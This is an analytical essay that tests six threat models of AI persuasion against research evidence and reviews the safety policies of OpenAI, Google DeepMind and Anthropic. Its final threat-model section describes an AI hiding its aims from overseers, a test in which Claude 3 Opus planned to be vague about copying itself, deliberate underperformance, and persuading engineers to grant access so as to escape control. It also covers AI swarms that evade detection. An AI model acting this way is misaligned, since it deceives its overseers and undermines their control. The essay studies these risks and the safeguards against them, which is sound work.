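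## Threat models tested against the evidence

People who worry about persuasive AI have at least six threat models in mind, and the evidence bears on some much more than others. Here, a step in a threat model counts as supported if researchers tested it and it held, failed if they tested it and it didn't hold, and untested if nobody has tried to test it.

A study that finds no effect counts against a threat model only if it would probably have found one had the model been true. In symbols:

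odds after = odds before × P(no effect found | true) / P(no effect found | false)

Suppose someone gives a threat model a 50% chance of being right, and a study then finds no effect. If the study had an 80% chance of detecting the predicted effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the likelihood ratio of the null result is 0.20 / 0.95, and the model's chance of being right falls to about 17%. If the study had only a 10% chance of detecting the effect, that chance falls only to 49%. Most of the null results on AI and violence come from studies that, like the second one, had little chance of detecting an effect.

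### Everyday use and mass opinion

Tomaino asks whether AI's biases could eventually become our own. The chain would be:

1. Very large numbers of people use chatbots routinely (supported).
2. They ask about subjects on which the answers lean one way (some do, but how many is unclear).
3. Ordinary answers change what they think (failed in the most direct test).
4. Small changes build up over years and spread to people's friends (untested).

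*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models instructed to argue for a side with models that simply answered questions. The models told to argue persuaded people, but the others had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance they would care about. This is evidence against the third step. The eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla is further evidence against it, since even a deliberately slanted chatbot barely moved opinion.

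Another objection is that chatbots compete with everything else people hear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that exposure to several viewpoints could limit the influence of any one source. Proponents can reply that competing sources cancel out only if they lean different ways, and assistants trained on similar text may share the same biases. They can also cite Tomaino's finding that people argue back less with an AI. The reply is reasonable, but it holds only if ordinary answers have some effect that could add up.

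A better test would be to compare the opinions of heavy and light users of a popular assistant before and after an update that changed its answers on one issue. If a gap opened between the two groups at the update and kept growing, this threat model would become much more likely. Finding no gap in a large sample after a year would largely rule it out.

Safeguards against this threat are fairly cheap. Outsiders could regularly audit chatbots' political answers, and schools could teach people how chatbots persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that brief teaching helps. However, the International AI Safety Report found limited evidence for this approach and noted that people who know a lot about AI are just as easy to deceive as others.

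### Generated incitement in tense places

Harari's account of Myanmar becomes a prediction about generative AI if a machine writes the posts as well as ranking them.

1. Someone uses AI to produce inflammatory rumours, images or recordings (supported).
2. Ranking shows them to more people than a chronological feed would (supported for hostile posts on Twitter, but not measured during a riot).
3. In a tense place, hateful content leads some people to attack (supported, mainly by the German studies).
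4. The violence is worse than it would have been with incitement that people wrote themselves (untested, with some evidence against).

The International AI Safety Report summarises an experiment with 8,221 participants in which AI-written propaganda moved opinion by 21.2 percentage points and real covert propaganda moved it by 23. The AI-written propaganda was therefore about as persuasive as the human-written propaganda, but not more so. The report also puts the AI-generated share of content flagged as misleading on social media at only about 1%, though that figure will be too low if the people flagging it fail to recognise AI content.

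Sceptics can say that incitement was never scarce, since the rumour that preceded the Southport riot was only a false name and a short story. But a fake recording of a threat is more convincing than a claim that someone made one, and AI can produce the recording within minutes of a real event, in languages that few moderators speak. That could matter a great deal in a country like Myanmar.

The strongest evidence for this threat model would be a riot in which dated records show that an AI-generated image or recording spread before the first attack, and that there was less violence wherever the platform removed it early. The threat model would look weaker if generated material kept appearing only after riots had started.

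The best safeguards here have little to do with AI. Platforms need moderators who know the local language, and a way to slow forwarding and demote rumours in a crisis. Removing hateful posts quickly seems to have reduced attacks in Germany. Labelling content as AI-generated is less promising, because the International AI Safety Report finds that it has not reduced manipulation.

### AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes a more organised danger. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions in real time. Such a swarm needs little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts posted near-identical text on a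 schedule, and detection software looks for that similarity.

1. One operator runs thousands of convincing accounts (the components exist, but nobody has shown full swarms in wide use).
2. Platforms and users fail to spot them (supported on a small scale).
3. The accounts reach many real people (failed for earlier operations run by humans).
4. Readers mistake them for independent people, and change their views or fall silent (untested for swarms).

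*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea to African countries, says that fully autonomous swarms are not yet proven to be widely deployed. It doesn't count human-led campaigns that merely use generative AI, so it probably excludes most of the operations OpenAI has caught.

The covert experiment on Reddit is the best evidence for the second step. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, notes that the experiment's accounts changed minds more often than about 98% of real users. The accounts also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Ordinary persuasion experiments leave out such deception, so they may understate what a swarm could do.

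Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They blame the cost and slow pace of human labour, limits that AI would remove. This explanation is only partly convincing, because making posts cheaper doesn't by itself attract readers. But a swarm of AI accounts that joined existing discussions would already have an audience.

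Fake consensus would exploit people's sensible habit of believing a claim more when many others repeat it. Suppose a reader gives a rumour a 10% chance of being true, and people are 1.5 times as likely to repeat it if it is true. If ten people repeat it independently, the reader's estimate should rise to about 86%. If one operator controls all ten accounts, they count as only one person, and the estimate should rise to about 14%. The reader usually can't tell whether the accounts are independent.

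Intimidation may be the more serious use. Myanmar's army needed hundreds of people for its covert operation on Facebook, and a handful of people could do similar work with a swarm of AI accounts. A critic who receives 300 death threats can't tell how many came from real people, so fake accounts would frighten people almost as well as real ones. But fake accounts can't physically join a mob, so a swarm seems better suited to silencing moderates, as Schissler thinks Facebook users did in Myanmar, than to replacing rioters.

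People might learn to distrust strangers online, and a fake consensus would then no longer persuade them. Schroeder and colleagues answer that this distrust would also do harm, by driving people into private groups or silence. They add that some operators may even want the public to discover their swarms. This is a fair point about democracy, but the harm is different from mass persuasion.

Researchers could test the fourth step quite easily by placing people in discussions of a mild subject, varying how many hostile AI accounts take part, and counting how many people still express a minority view. A large drop in that count as hostile accounts increased would make this threat model more likely. Platform records showing that a swarm's targets had stopped posting would also make it more likely, while audits that kept finding swarms with hardly any human readers would make it less likely.

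Schroeder and colleagues want continuous monitoring for suspicious coordination, with public audits, because this doesn't require anyone to judge what is true. They also propose optional "AI shields" that label or hide posts from likely swarms. They doubt platforms will act voluntarily, since fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They suggest barring platforms that don't comply from advertising markets or app stores.

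### Control of a dominant assistant

An AI model's ordinary answers seem to persuade nobody, but instructing it to persuade makes a large difference, so it matters who can give those instructions. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, worries that politicians might use AI to tighten their hold on power.

1. Most people in a country come to rely on one assistant (not yet the case in most places).
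2. Whoever controls it gives it a hidden slant (technically easy for the owner).
3. Users don't notice (supported).
4. The slant changes opinions that matter politically (mixed results).
5. It survives leaks, audits and competition (untested).

A company can slant its own assistant by changing its instructions, but anyone else would have to tamper with the model. According to the International AI Safety Report, researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established that such tampering is feasible in practice, and experts disagree about whether security measures would stop it. Outsiders can also try to influence the training data. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that software collecting AI training text will pick them up.

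The evidence on the fourth step is mixed. In one experiment listed in the International AI Safety Report, 1,506 people spent about five minutes writing about social media with the help of slanted AI suggestions. Their beliefs moved by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% detected the bias. The eight-week experiment found almost no shift. People may absorb a slant more readily when it is part of the work they are doing, but the studies also differed in subject and length, so the gap could have other causes.

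A company that did this would risk losing its users if somebody exposed it. That risk is probably the strongest reason for doubt in a country with several good assistants and a free press, but it is a much weaker reason where a government can ban the alternatives. Omissions are also hard to catch, because an assistant that never mentions a minister's scandal has said nothing false. The persuasion experiments tested arguments, so they provide almost no evidence about omissions.

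Regular audits in several languages could reveal a sudden shift in an assistant's political behaviour that suited its owner or a government. The case for this threat would be strong if users' opinions then moved the same way and other people's did not, but weak if insiders or journalists exposed every attempt within days. To guard against this threat, companies should publish the assistant's instructions, allow outside audits and make sure that no single executive can secretly change its political behaviour. Keeping rival assistants available would also help.

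### Long private conversations and violence

1. A person with a grievance or delusion talks to a chatbot for hours (supported by case reports).
2. The chatbot agrees or encourages (supported by case reports).
3. This strengthens the person's belief or intention (supported for conspiracy theories, untested for violence).
4. The person commits an attack that would not otherwise have happened (untested).

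This threat model has the most alarming stories and the least systematic evidence. The International AI Safety Report provides some support for its early steps. Several studies have found that products built to maximise engagement, including some companion apps, can foster dependence, reinforce harmful beliefs or encourage dangerous actions. The report also says that people who use AI for longer and in more personal ways are more likely to find it persuasive. This may be partly because developers train chatbots on people's approval, which can reward telling users what they want to hear.

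Some attackers would have disturbing chat logs even if chatbots had no effect on anyone, so counting such cases can't show that chatbots contribute to violence. Chatbots could still have an effect, and this objection doesn't rule out timestamped messages, like those in the Windsor Castle case, as evidence of one.

A randomised trial comparing more and less agreeable chatbots could resolve much of the uncertainty about this threat model. The threat model would become more probable if users of the less agreeable version made fewer threats and were arrested less often, and considerably less probable if a trial with tens of millions of users found no difference.

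The obvious safeguard is a chatbot that doesn't endorse delusions or plans to hurt people, even late in a long conversation, and directs users to human help. Developers can evidently influence this, since Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote conspiracy theories while other models complied. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a community safety report and new protections for teenagers from October 2026. Such measures are worth having even if chatbots cause very few attacks, because a chatbot's agreeableness can also harm suicidal people.

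### An advanced AI that persuades key people

Tadepalli describes the most dramatic scenario, in which an AI that can't yet act in the world on its own convinces humans to act for it.

1. An AI has aims that its developers don't share (a matter for alignment research, not persuasion research).
2. It hides them from the people overseeing it (shown only in artificial tests).
3. It persuades someone with real power, such as an engineer who controls its access to the internet (untested).
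4. That person's help lets it escape control (untested).

For the second step, the International AI Safety Report reproduces a test in which researchers told Claude 3 Opus to defend its goal at all costs. When supposed managers asked about a copy it seemed to have made of itself, the model planned to be vague and said it wasn't sure how that could have happened. The report also lists an experiment in which AI sabotage raised people's error rate by 40 percentage points. The 108 participants worked for half an hour with 40,000-word documents and had a financial incentive to do well. This experiment is closer to the scenario than any on policy opinions, but misleading someone about a long document is far easier than recruiting them.

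Neither the research on social media and violence nor the persuasion experiments test the last two steps. Tadepalli's observation that AI has had little visible effect on elections is weak evidence here, because this AI would need only a few people, and their job would be to read what it writes. Suppose 50 employees could each grant a dangerous permission, and the AI has a 2% chance of persuading any one of them. Its chance of persuading at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If every permission required both members of one of 25 fixed pairs, and people decided independently, the chance would fall to about 1%. (An argument good enough to convince one member might well convince the other, so the real protection would be smaller.)

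People disagree about how persuasive an AI could become. Linch counts deception, relationship-building and changing what everyone believes to be common knowledge as persuasion, and rates current systems somewhere between an average person and an average professional. That estimate relies more on the lack of visible effects in the world than on the experiments. It may be right about today's systems, but the threat model concerns future ones.

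*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that an AI could persuade careful people without getting them to act against their own interests, which sceptics of this scenario doubt any words could do. A market maker buys shares from people who want to sell now and sells them later to people who want to buy, so both sides gain and the market maker takes a cut. An AI could likewise look for actions that benefit both itself and the person it is talking to, then present true evidence of the benefit. For example, it might correctly tell an engineer that giving it wider access would finish a project a month early.

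Binder concludes that an AI could be at least as persuasive as honest argument allows, and that for a sufficiently intelligent AI, even this minimum is probably superhuman. The argument is good, but it assumes that powerful people often have something to gain from actions that serve the AI's ends. An organisation can reduce those gains by punishing staff who break security rules, however good their reasons.

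Realistic exercises would provide the first real evidence. A company could have a model try to talk trained staff into granting permissions that its rules forbid. Frequent success, or a real incident of the same kind, would make this threat model more likely. Repeated failure by increasingly capable models would make it less likely, though a model hiding its abilities might fail on purpose. Besides requiring joint approval, companies facing this threat should monitor what an AI tells the employees who oversee it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolating models during research and closely monitoring them in internal use. Isolation alone would not be enough, because the people who run the isolated system still read the model's answers.

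### The International AI Safety Report and the EU code

The International AI Safety Report's caution about persuasion matches the evidence well. It distinguishes the strong effects found in experiments from the limited evidence of such effects elsewhere, and gives distribution costs as one reason for the gap. Its comparison of AI with human persuaders is now dated, because the report appeared before the June 2026 experiments in which AI beat elite debaters. The report also notes that research has moved from mass-broadcasting misleading content towards subtler dangers such as flattery and emotional exploitation, and calls for more work on systems that distribute content, such as social media platforms.

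According to the report, the evidence for every proposed safeguard is mixed. Training a model to tell the truth requires someone to define truth and can accidentally reward subtler deception. Rules strict enough to prevent manipulation could make chatbots less useful as tutors.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that companies must assess. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The evidence doesn't show that persuasion is as dangerous as the other three, but it does justify making companies assess manipulation, since they hold the data that outsiders need.

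### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. The policy bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" threshold in a tracked category until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* limits tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, including restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the policy's changes.

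That reasoning fits the evidence on mass opinion, where effects outside experiments look small and tend to fade. It fits the other threat models less well, because riots are sudden and the deaths they cause are permanent, and because rules for customers don't restrain the company itself or a model with aims of its own.

The law has since made OpenAI address the subject again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets European and Californian rules, covers harmful manipulation. The framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and in some cases to internal use where a model might get around oversight. The sixth threat model would begin with such internal use. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026,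 but the reason was a model's hacking ability.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its policy in September 2025. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for a model that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. The company calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderately strict security against theft of such a model, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

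It is fair to call the harm slow when it is a change in mass opinion, but not when it is a riot that starts the evening after a rumour. The modest security level is still defensible, because small, freely available models can already be made very persuasive and a propagandist has little need to steal a better one. The company doesn't give this reason. The larger gap is that the framework has no threshold for a company that decides to steer its own users. It covers only misuse by outsiders and insiders, and it treats insiders as the lesser concern because it considers background checks and access limits enough to stop them.

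The company has at least tested the danger directly. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers told models to manipulate people about subjects such as investments and dietary supplements. The models were least effective on health, and success in one area did not predict success in another, which is another reason not to infer an effect on violence from experiments about economic policy. The models used manipulative tactics most when explicitly told to, so people who instruct models to manipulate are again a bigger concern than ordinary use.

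Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties its safety levels partly to what a model can do with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to the International AI Safety Report. Version 2.2, one of twelve such company policies listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by the research organisation METR, set no threshold for persuasion, on the grounds that the capability was not yet well enough understood. That was accurate, but it is a reason to study persuasion rather than leave it out. Even before setting a threshold, a company could, for example, require tests of how its models respond to users who describe plans for violence.
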